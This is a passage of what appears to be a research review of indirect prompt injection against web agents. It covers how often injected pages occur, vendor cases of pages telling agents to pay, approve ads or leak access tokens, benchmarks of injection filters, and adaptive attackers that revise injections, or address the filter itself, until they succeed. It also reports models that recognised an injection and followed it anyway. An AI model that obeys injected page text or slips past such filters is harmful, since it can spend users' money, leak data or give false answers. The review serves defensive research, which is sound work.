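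Models followed more injected instructions when they received a page as plain text than when they received it in a format that kept some of its structure. That structure can show that a passage is hidden. For example, HTML can include the styling that makes a sentence white on a white background, but plain text extracted from the page drops that styling, so the sentence looks like any other line.

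Runs that failed because pages were too long account for little of that gap. Among the runs that finished, the models followed 3.9% of injections in plain text, 1.4% in HTML and 0.3% in raw server responses. With the structured snapshot of the rendered page, only 3.5% of runs failed, and the models followed 1.1% of injections.

A harder problem is that the four formats don't contain the same text. A snapshot of the rendered page may leave out comments and switched-off blocks, and in those runs the model had no injection to follow. Raw responses leave out nothing, and the models followed the fewest injections in them, which supports the idea that structure helps. But raw responses also surround an injection with far more text, which may make a model less likely to act on it. A cleaner test would give a model the same passage twice, once with the styling that hides it and once without.

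The closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and the small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These trials measure changes to a summary, and many of the requests were harmless, so the results can't show how often an agent would send money or delete a file. An agent might refuse a payment more readily than a change of language, or it might pay because the payment looks like part of its task. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that real agents could be either more or less susceptible. They also tested each text as they found it, and attackers who revise their text succeed far more often.

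### Pages aimed at agents that can pay

Most reports of malicious pages in 2026 come from companies that sell protection against them. The reports describe individual attacks well but contain little information about how common the attacks are.

Google scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the matches, and had people check the results. In April 2026 it reported finding pranks, hints for AI summaries, self-promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and a small number of malicious injections. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The attempts at data theft were crude, and Google described one of them as a site author's experiment. Malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no page counts, so the increase could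 be only a few pages.

The security vendor Forcepoint published its own real-world examples the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, had described more serious cases in March. Its paper *Fooling AI Agents* covers a scam advert for military-style glasses whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes, make a donation, take out a subscription or send $5,000. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the aims Unit 42 recorded, whereas injected commands of all kinds made up about 1% of Khodayari's collection. The gap may only reflect where each team looked, since Unit 42 used its company's own telemetry. Unit 42 also didn't say how many pages its percentages cover.

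In July, the security vendor Zscaler described two campaigns that used search-engine tricks to bring agents to their pages. The first used a page that posed as documentation for a piece of software. In hidden text, the attackers told agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and gave them ways to pay by card or cryptocurrency. The page showed human visitors the same payment options, so it could cheat them too. Zscaler traced ten such sites to one GitHub account. One of them is the running-shoe site in Unit 42's report, so the two companies were partly describing the same operation.

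Zscaler then built an agent with a browser and a payment tool that used no real money, and ran it with 26 models. Four made the payment: two Llama models from Meta and two Gemini models from Google. Zscaler reported only whether each model paid, so the results don't show how often repeated attempts would succeed. The test deliberately left out a spending limit and a request for approval, either of which might have stopped the payments.

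The second campaign imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell AI systems that the copy was the official site. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it read the page alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it read the page alone. Access to the real site seems to have mattered more in this test than the choice of model.

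Some attackers on GitHub chose their targets more carefully. Nakibly and Babo, of the security vendor Radware, found 43 attacks among the 2,281 items, about one for every 3.3 million items they searched. More than half targeted the agents that projects use to sort reports, review changes or run automatic checks, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields. In July 2026, for example, somebody filed an ordinary-looking bug report with a Google coding project and hid a comment in it with instructions for the project's agent to copy an access token to a place where it could leak.

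Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When the researchers removed HTML comments from the input, no model carried out any. This fix is simple and effective on GitHub, where comments contain almost all the hidden text. It would help much less on the wider web, where comments contain about 4% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected.

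In the GitHub study, the rate of hidden text addressed to AI systems rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new bug reports and proposed changes between June and September 2026. The largest and fastest-growing group was hidden notes that projects left for their own agents, and attacks don't account for most of the growth. These notes are also risky, because anyone who can post a comment can forge one.

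Criminals have also tried the technique in email. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes fake invoices for about $88,000 that contained invisible instructions for email agents. Sublime Security spotted the invoices in October.

### No confirmed losses

None of these reports documents a confirmed loss. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign Zscaler describes had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad reviewer. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, mentions "financial losses", but the phrase comes from a summary marked as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report doesn't support it.

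The lack of confirmed losses is only mildly reassuring, because a user could easily overlook a $3 charge or assume the agent had made a mistake. Companies that run agents are in a better position to know because they can record what their agents encounter. Perplexity has captured injections from its own deployed agent this way.

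## Tests of filters that scan page content

Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a web agent, used the injections it captured to build and test content filters. In tests by Perplexity and several university groups, the best small models trained to detect injections caught more than nine in ten attacks like those in their training data, in a fraction of a second. Filters did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. They also flagged some harmless pages, and because injections are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms would probably produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

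### From page to verdict

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes Perplexity's first published filter. Its developers mark every tool that can return text written by strangers, such as those that open web pages, emails and calendar entries. Whenever the agent uses a marked tool, the software sends the raw result to the filter without any AI-written summary, because an injection may already have influenced the summary.

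The software cuts a long page into chunks, and a classifier scores them all at once. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the filter flags the whole page. The scan runs while the agent's model plans its next step, so it should add little delay.

Each segment of a page that a filter checks is another chance of a false alarm, so the filter's false-positive rate can be much higher per page than per segment. In an example from *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a group of detectors wrongly flags 2.48% of harmless text segments. If pages have 6.7 segments on average and the errors are independent, the group will flag 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7, or about 15.5%, of harmless pages.

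When BrowseSafe flags a page, the software replaces it with a short notice to the agent's model. The notice explains why the page is missing, because the model might otherwise try again as if there had been a technical fault. It leaves out the injected text so that the model can't follow it by accident and the attacker can't learn from the agent's reply. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), the task ends at a flagged step unless a person authorises that step. Anthropic uses filters that check for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements, and adjust the model's behaviour when they find an attack.

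### What a score of 0.904 means

BrowseSafe describes a classifier trained on 11,039 pages and tested on another 3,680. About half the pages contained an injection. Early versions of the classifier had memorised typical attack vocabulary, so harmless look-alikes, such as hidden form fields and code comments, were added to pages with and without injections. Across more than 20 models, average accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages with no look-alikes to 81.2% on pages with three.

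Most filter tests report a score called F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection. Recall is the share of pages with an injection that the filter flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. BrowseSafe had a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 84.1%, for an F1 of 0.904. GPT-5 scored about 0.85. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 rarely raised a false alarm, but it scored about 0.35 because it caught only a fifth of the attacks.

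Detection rate is easy to confuse with balanced accuracy. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that BrowseSafe had a detection rate of 91%, according to Perplexity. That number matches the filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks it caught and the share of harmless pages it let through. The filter missed about 16% of the attacks, while a 91% detection rate would mean it missed 9%.

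The tested models were better at detecting injections in hidden parts of the page, such as comments and form fields, than injections rewritten to blend into the visible text. Hidden text may therefore be easier for a filter to catch, provided its training data included that hiding place. F1 fell to 0.788 on placements withheld from training, but only to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack, and it did not fall on unfamiliar websites.

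### Pairs of pages that differ only in the injection

The first BrowseSafe pages were mostly artificial. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues started with about 1.15 million pages that Perplexity's agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. An existing filter or a list of suspicious patterns had flagged each one. Three language models each classified every page twice, and the team kept the 58,036 pages that were classified as containing a working injection at least four times out of six.

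A model then replaced names and private details but kept each injection's wording, and the team made a copy of each page with the injection removed. After further checks, 32,187 pairs from production remained. The team added 6,488 from the older dataset, for a total of 38,675.

Each attacked page is paired with a harmless version that differs only in lacking the injection. Without this pairing, if the attacked pages came mostly from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, a filter could score well by recognising forums rather than injections.

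Page selection still affects the results. A production injection entered the dataset only if existing tools had flagged the page and language models then agreed about it, so attacks that models tend to miss are probably under-represented. The dataset's labels class 96% of the injections as explicit in style.

The rule that every injection must appear in all four views also favours visible text. Only about 8% of the pairs have an injection labelled as being where readers wouldn't normally see it, such as in a comment or a hidden form field, whereas nearly all the injections in the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues were out of sight. Scores on *BrowseSafe++* therefore mostly measure how filters handle text that a person could also read.

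### Training a detector on the pairs

The team used 29,500 of the pairs to train two detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard. One reads text and the other reads screenshots. Each has 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is very small by current standards.

The detector gives each page x a score f(x), and a higher score means more suspicion. For an attacked page x⁺ and its harmless twin x⁻, training minimises

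½ × [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ × softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

The part in square brackets is a classification loss. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) turns the score into a probability and is larger when the detector gives the correct label a low probability. The label is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless page.

The remaining part is a ranking loss, which penalises the detector unless the attacked page outscores its twin by well over a margin m. It uses the function softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), which is near zero when z is well below zero and rises steadily when z is above zero. The constant λ sets the weight of this loss. For the text detector, m is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

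A help page might score 1.8 without an injection and 2.0 with one. Both scores mark the page as suspicious, perhaps because help pages are full of commands. The softplus term is log(1 + e^0.3), or about 0.85. If training lowers the harmless copy's score to −2, the term falls to 0.03. The two copies are otherwise identical, so the detector can widen the gap between their scores only by responding to the injection.

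The classification loss is still necessary because, in real use, the detector gets one page with no twin to compare it with. It scores overlapping 512-token stretches of that page and takes the highest as the page's score.

### Catching attacks without flagging everything

Chen and colleagues tested the text detector and 16 other models, 15 general-purpose and one built only to classify, on the 9,175 remaining pairs. The 16 models received a written policy to prefer "safe" unless a page showed clear malicious intent, but they didn't receive the user's request. The table gives the range across HTML, Markdown and the accessibility tree for seven of the detectors. The shares of attacks caught are calculated from the published scores.

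| Detector | F1 (out of 100) | Attacked pages caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained) | 92.98–98.29 | 92–98% | 1.35–7.40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.30–91.55 | 96–97% | 13.82–15.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.96–89.67 | 97–98% | 19.13–21.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.44–89.54 | 98–99% | 20.98–27.64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.44–86.50 | 77–80% | 3.77–4.84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.80–73.90 | 94–98% | 66.92–71.10% |
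| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76–26.15 | 11–16% | 1.41–6.45% |

F1 alone would be a poor guide to choosing among these models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are only five to seven F1 points apart, but they would behave very differently in a product. GPT-6 Astra caught nearly all the attacks but flagged about one in seven harmless pages. Opus 5.5 flagged about one in 25 harmless pages but missed at least a fifth of the attacks. Haiku 4.5 caught almost every attack because it flagged most pages.

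Refusals also complicate the scoring. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify between a quarter and a third of the pages. It wrongly flagged 6.53% of the harmless HTML pages it classified, but if refusals count as flags, its false positive rate on HTML pages rises to 23.57%.

The small detector had the best F1 in every view and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, against at least $18.95 for the frontier models. Some of its lead is probably because its test pages were produced by the same process as its training pages, while the frontier models had only the written policy.

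The detector's developers can also set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, though it may then miss more attacks. On Markdown pages, a stricter threshold cut the share of harmless pages flagged from 7.40% to 0.88%, but it also cut the share of attacks caught from about 94% to 84%. On HTML pages, a strict threshold barely reduced detection, and the detector still caught about 97% of attacks while flagging 0.83% of harmless pages.

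Chen and colleagues then used the detector, at its ordinary threshold, to filter pages for an agent that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and read Markdown. The filter reduced the success rate of unrevised injections from 4.00% to 1.37% of tasks. But it also blocked pages the agent needed, which reduced completion of harmless tasks from 97.85% to 91.21%. This is a poor trade-off, especially since every task in the attack test contained an injection and hardly any real task does. A filter has more successful attacks to prevent when attackers revise their text. Blocking can also help an attacker who only wants to disrupt the task, and a few of the successful attacks achieved their goal on pages the filter had blocked.

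### Why most alarms would be false

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 pages per million. In a million such pages, a filter with BrowseSafe-Guard's best false-positive rate, 1.35%, would flag about 13,500 harmless pages and nearly all of the 8 with injections, so only about one flagged page in 1,700 would contain an injection. A filter with GPT-6 Astra's false-positive rate on HTML would flag about 143,000 harmless pages.

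In general, suppose a share p of pages has an injection, and the filter flags a share R of those and a share F of the rest. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Half the pages in the benchmark contain an injection, so p is 0.5 and almost 99% of the small detector's alarms on HTML are genuine. On the open web, with the same R and F, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

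Both numbers in the example are uncertain. The figure of 8 per million is a lower bound, though it includes text in server headers that most web agents never receive. Agents also read content that no public crawl covers, such as the shared documents and emails that supplied about a fifth of the *BrowseSafe++* pairs. Perplexity hasn't said how many pages its agent read, so its captures don't give a better rate.

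The 1.35% rate applies only to HTML, and most of the harmless pages used to measure it are edited copies of pages that an existing filter or pattern list had flagged. These pages probably contain more suspicious-looking text than the average page, so the rate on ordinary pages may well be lower.

Even if injections were a hundred times as common and the false-positive rate were a tenth as high, more than 60% of alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be genuine at 8 injections per million, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0008%. A test with 9,175 harmless pages can't establish a rate that low, because a filter that raised no false alarms on any of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.03%.

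How much this matters depends on what happens after a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1.35%, an agent that opens twenty harmless pages per errand would hit at least one false alarm in about 24% of errands, if the errors are independent. Most users won't mind if the agent can use another page. If each alarm stops the task or interrupts them with a question, they will probably learn to ignore the filter or switch it off. BrowseSafe suggests that developers whose product recovers smoothly from a blocked page could accept a false-positive rate of 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks.

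### The same injection in different views

A model may flag an injection in one view of a page and miss it in another, even when all the views contain the full text. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, caught 73.70% of the attacks in its best text view and 87.68% in at least one of the three views.

False alarms also add up when a filter combines all three views. The model wrongly flagged 34.95% of harmless accessibility trees, so the combined filter would flag at least that share of harmless pages.

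Switching to Markdown lowered recall by about 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that gave the model a new role, claimed that certain tools were available or tried to override the user's preferences. It lowered recall by only about 4 points for direct orders to ignore earlier instructions.

Switching from text to screenshots hurt some models more than others. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.43 in its best text view to 37.53, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost less than five points. The trained screenshot detector scored 93.32 and flagged 6.08% of harmless pages. Developers therefore learn little about how well a filter will protect an agent that works from screenshots if they test it only on HTML.

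### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

A model that flags an injection when classifying a page may still follow it when acting as an agent. After the classification test, Chen and colleagues gave fifteen of the models the same attacked pages along with a task to finish, and another model judged whether each one followed the injection. It found 11,035 cases in which one did. In 8,182 of them (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it.

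For comparison, a calculation from the published scores suggests that the fifteen models flagged about 78% of all attacked Markdown pages on average. If flagging an injection had no connection with following it, the share flagged should be roughly similar among the cases where models followed the injection. Taking the models together, being able to recognise an injection therefore seems to have offered little protection. This is only a rough check, because some models contributed many more cases than others.

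Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 15.83%, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra.

These rates are much higher than the 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks on which unrevised injections succeeded in the team's other test. Much of the difference probably comes from what each test counted. Here the judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone or a failed attempt at an action, while the other test counted only attacks that reached their full goal. The agents were also told to finish the whole task without pausing for confirmation, which may have made them less cautious.

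Still, the result is a good reason to run the filter as a separate step. A model told to look for injections finds many that it would otherwise act on while doing a task. For the same reason, a high detection score is weak evidence of how safe the same model would be as an agent.

### Attacks without an instruction

Most filters look for instructions to the agent, but some attacks contain none. A page might include a duplicate form that sends personal details to the attacker, or an image altered so that a captioning model produces a wrong caption.

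*WAInjectBench*, first released by Liu and colleagues in 2025, tested 12 detectors. The best text detector caught 92% to 96% of two sets of attacks that contained explicit instructions, but only 40% to 61% of several other sets. No text detector caught more than about 8% of attacks without explicit instructions, and most caught none.

Text detectors caught about 1% of malicious pop-ups, while GPT-4o, working from screenshots, caught 75%. Neither approach did well when the attacker altered an image in ways people can't see.

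The detectors in *WAInjectBench* are now old, and none was trained on attacks against web agents. But such training didn't solve the problem. A simple text classifier went from catching none of one set of malicious forum posts to catching 90% after being trained on that set, but it still caught none of the other attacks.

### Good scores that don't travel

BrowseSafe did much worse in other researchers' tests. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five published sets of attacks. It missed 7% to 10% of the attacks in the two sets made up of malicious posts, messages and similar text with clear instructions. It missed 74% to 89% of those in the other three sets, which used forms, pop-ups and altered pixels. The failure on altered pixels is expected because BrowseSafe reads only text, but the failure on pop-ups is more worrying.

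Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, got similar results from a broader test of fifteen released detectors. The test used what an agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and bank records. These aren't web pages, but a web agent's filter may have to scan them too. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless items. At that setting, one detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of attacks on one benchmark and 2.1% on another.

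The form of the training data seems to explain these results. PIGuard was trained on full examples in the format of the benchmark where it did well. Its training data also included many of the attack instructions from a third test, but only as short, separate prompts. When those instructions appeared inside a tool's output, PIGuard caught them no more often than unfamiliar ones. The detector that did best on both agent benchmarks was trained on text in the format agents receive.

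False alarms were more predictable. At default settings, detectors that flagged many harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, with rates ranging from none to over 90%. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs on one benchmark, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks. There, it classified with full confidence a bank's message confirming a password change as an attack. A developer choosing a filter would do better to run it on a few thousand of the agent's own harmless pages than to rely on a published ranking.

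### Newer detectors

WebSentinel first picks out the parts of a page that attackers tend to use, such as forms, comments and pop-ups. A language model then checks whether each part fits the rest of the page. For example, a second form for details the page already collects would look out of place, even if it contained no instruction. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.1%. Without the rest of the page, the system missed about half of one set of attacks and wrongly flagged more than half of one set of harmless pages. Many of the rules that pick out the parts match the code of the sites and attacks in the test, so other websites would be a harder test.

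Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed *SnapGuard* to be fast. The detector works from the screenshot alone. It measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image, because malicious content tended to make screenshots unusually smooth. The team sets the threshold for this measure to match an acceptable false-positive rate. The detector also extracts the visible text and looks for wording that urges an action. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per page, against 14.50 for GPT-4o, and had a slightly better F1, 0.75 against 0.71. An F1 of 0.75 is still weak. A filter with precision and recall both at 75% would miss a quarter of the attacks, so SnapGuard makes more sense as a fast first check than as the only one.

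*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest published results, from two small models that read a page's HTML, a screenshot and the user's request together. The models were trained on about 177,000 examples. Both caught over 99% of attacks in the paper's own test set and every attack in four test sets from other researchers. They flagged about 0.25% of steps in harmless tasks from WebArena, a standard set of practice websites. On the *WARD* test set, BrowseSafe raised no false alarms but caught only 19.4% of attacks.

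Cao and colleagues also addressed a weakness that other filters share. A filter built on a language model reads the attacker's text too, so the attacker can include instructions to the filter. Before it was trained to resist such instructions, the larger WARD model caught as few as 17.32% of the attacks that included them. Afterwards it caught all of them, including ones with wording it hadn't seen in training.

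Even a false alarm rate of 0.25% would mean about 2,500 per million harmless steps. High catch rates may also fall once attackers target a particular filter. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a range of defences, including WARD, against pop-ups rewritten to get past each one. About 92% of these attacks reached their goal, averaged across all the defences rather than for WARD alone.

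## Tests of trained and prompted models against attackers who adapt

When a content filter misses a planted instruction, the agent's own model has to ignore it. Developers train their models to do this, and a well-trained model now resists almost every attack reused without changes. Attackers who revise their text after each failure still succeed often, although the newest models resist them much better than older ones.

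### Training on simulated attacks

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models against injection. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

OpenAI starts with tasks it already uses to teach ordinary skills, such as researching a question online. When the agent is about to read a web page or an email, the software lets a second model, the attacker, edit one part of it. On the council's site, that part might be a resident's comment below the collection times. For an agent that works from screenshots, it might be a banner advert. The attacker can't change the user's request.

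The agent then continues, and an automatic check tests whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished the user's task. The agent earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the task, because a model that refused every task would resist every attack but be useless.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, give the exact rewards they used to train a small open model in a similar way:

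- 1 if the attack fails and the agent finishes the task;
- −0.2 if the attack fails but the agent doesn't finish the task;
- −1 if the attack succeeds, even if the agent also finishes the task.

These numbers affect how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose it is reading a suspicious page and can either stop or carry on. If it carries on, the attack succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the agent finishes the task. Carrying on earns an average of

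(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

while stopping earns −0.2. Carrying on therefore pays better whenever p is below 0.6, which is a lot of risk to accept. If a successful attack cost 10 points instead of 1, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.11. A developer might prefer that for an agent that can send money, though the agent would probably abandon more harmless tasks.

The choice of attacks used in training also matters. The researchers compared several ways of training the same model, and the table shows the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded. The fixed attacks came from templates. The adaptive attacker could plant several injections during one task and revise each after seeing how the agent responded to the previous one.

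| Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None against injection | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Fixed attacks only (PPO algorithm) | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| Fixed attacks only (GRPO algorithm) | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| Agent and attacker trained together | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| The same, then imitation of safe runs | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training on fixed attacks more than halved the success rate of fixed attacks but helped much less against the adaptive attacker. Training the agent and the attacker together worked better, since each kept facing new behaviour from the other. The biggest gain came from the last step, in which the researchers ran stronger models on the tasks under attack, kept the runs that completed the task safely, and trained the small model to imitate them. Against the adaptive attacker, the small model then completed its task safely in 76.2% of cases, up from 39.6% before any of this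 training.

The 0.2% may not hold against a more determined attacker. The researchers tested every version of the agent against the same attacking model and did not retrain that model to beat the finished agent. They also ran the tasks in simulated applications, not on live websites.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker that the company built for its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections that would make the browser's agent do something harmful, such as send an email or transfer money. Before settling on an attack, the model could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent against it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then used this record to revise the draft and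 try again.

Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hoped its own attacker would find weaknesses before anyone else did. Some of the attacks it found steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

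OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, focusing on attacks that the previous version failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. It plans to repeat this cycle as its attacker finds new weaknesses. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring.

OpenAI said the updated agent caught the resignation email and asked the user how to proceed, The Decoder reported. This tested an attack OpenAI already knew about. The company published no success rates with the update, so outsiders can't judge how much harder the update made new attacks.

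In this announcement, OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and compares the problem to online scams. The company says it aims to find attacks earlier and make them more expensive.

A stronger attacker, GPT-Red, followed in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained it against many different models at once, because an attacker that faced only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a trial on scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks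 to train GPT-5.6.

### Warnings in the prompt

A simpler defence is to add a warning to the prompt without changing the model. For example, a developer can tell the model to treat web pages only as information, or repeat the user's request after the page. This takes minutes and works with models the developer cannot retrain. But the model receives the warning and the page in the same stream of text, so an attacker can add text to the page meant to override the warning.

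Nasr and colleagues defeated spotlighting with revised attacks and had similar success against prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request. They found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with prompt defences and those that worked without them, which suggests that the defences did not block any whole class of attack.

Some warnings fail even against attacks that don't adapt. In the pop-up tests by Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah, unrevised pop-ups succeeded in 89.3% of runs against an undefended browser agent and in 89.4% to 93.7% of runs when its prompt included one of three published warnings. The 92% average mentioned earlier for revised pop-ups covers 21 defence configurations, but all the agents used a small open model that was easy to fool from the start.

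The failure of Meta SecAlign showed that training a model isn't automatically better than warning it. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed and only training against attacks optimised during training gave meaningful protection. The results for the small open model in *CoER* fit that pattern, and GPT-Red applies the same idea on a much larger scale.

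### Why replayed attacks make defences look safer

Researchers have often tested a new defence by replaying a published collection of attacks. The defence may do well only because those attacks were written for older models, or because its developers had seen similar examples when they designed it.

Nasr and colleagues set out a stricter standard, borrowed from computer security, that most later tests follow. The tester assumes the attacker knows how the defence works, can revise an attack to counter it, and has plenty of computing power. The attacker writes a batch of texts, runs them against the defence, scores the results and uses the highest-scoring texts to write the next batch.

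The team applied this standard to 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers mostly reported success rates near zero. Three of the four filters tested let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

Even an adaptive test can miss weaknesses, so a defence that withstands one may still be weak. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

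Recent models still do better against replayed attacks than against new ones. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on human-written attacks replayed from the public competition, and none worked. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, some attempts succeeded, though fewer than 4%.

### Up to 64 tries against seven agents

Chen and colleagues applied the stricter standard to web agents in a test called BrowseSafe-Adapt, which starts from injections in the *BrowseSafe++* dataset. They gave seven agents the same 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own pages, tools, files, messages and invented private data. They defined success for the attacker in each task in advance.

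The first attempt used the original injection. If it failed, one model analyzed the agent's run for the cause, and another rewrote the injection. The software then reset the sandbox and tried again, stopping at the first success or after 64 attempts. The rewriting model could change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

The table gives the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded. For revised injections, it also splits the results by the attacker's goal.

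| Agent's model | Original injection | Revised, to change something | Revised, to corrupt the answer | Revised, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
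| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The results for the original injections would be a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT-5.5 resisted them best, but it lost more than twice as many tasks to the attacker as Sonnet 5 did once the attacker could revise the injections. Kimi K2 tied for second against the original injections and came last against the revised ones.

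The attacker's goal also made a large difference. Sonnet 5 told the user something false, such as a wrong price, in 40.57% of the tasks where that was the goal, but it made an unwanted change, such as sending a message or altering a file, in only 7.90% of the tasks where the attack required one.

Chen and colleagues didn't test why, but a likely reason is that reporting what a page contains is part of the agent's job. A false price among other prices also looks less out of place than an email nobody asked for. The published rates imply that about seven in ten tasks had answer goals, so the overall figures mostly reflect those. The results for unwanted changes matter more for an agent that can spend money or send files, and those attacks still succeeded on most tasks against five of the seven agents.

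GPT-5.5 lost almost two-thirds of the tasks even though OpenAI had already trained it with attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The test didn't include GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained with the finished GPT-Red.

### Adding a filter

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent, using their own filter, BrowseSafe-Guard, to check each page first. The filter mostly slowed the attacker down. After eight attempts, the attacker had succeeded on 60.35% of tasks with the filter and 78.91% without it. After 64 attempts, it had succeeded on 84.18% with the filter and 93.55% without it.

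The average number of attempts per task rose from 9.73 to 16.98, counting each task the attacker never won as 64 attempts. This delay would help defenders more in a real product than in the sandbox, because a company can investigate or block an account or website that repeatedly triggers its filter, whereas the test did not penalize failed attempts.

The filter helped somewhat more on tasks where the attacker wanted to change something, reducing the attacker's success rate from 82.13% to 66.67%. When the goal was to corrupt an answer, the attacker still succeeded on 91.29% of tasks.

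### Newer models and stronger attackers

GPT-5.6 is a better test of what training can now achieve. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld some datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of the attacks in these deliberately hard tests. According to OpenAI, its ordinary abilities didn't suffer. The researchers still write that "robustness remains far from solved".

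A November 2026 test from Google DeepMind used a stronger attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, in eight teams that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts between them. The test used 100 artificial scenarios in which an AI assistant used software tools for a user. The attackers had to make the assistant take an unrelated and mostly harmless action, such as recording someone's blood pressure after booking a tutoring session.

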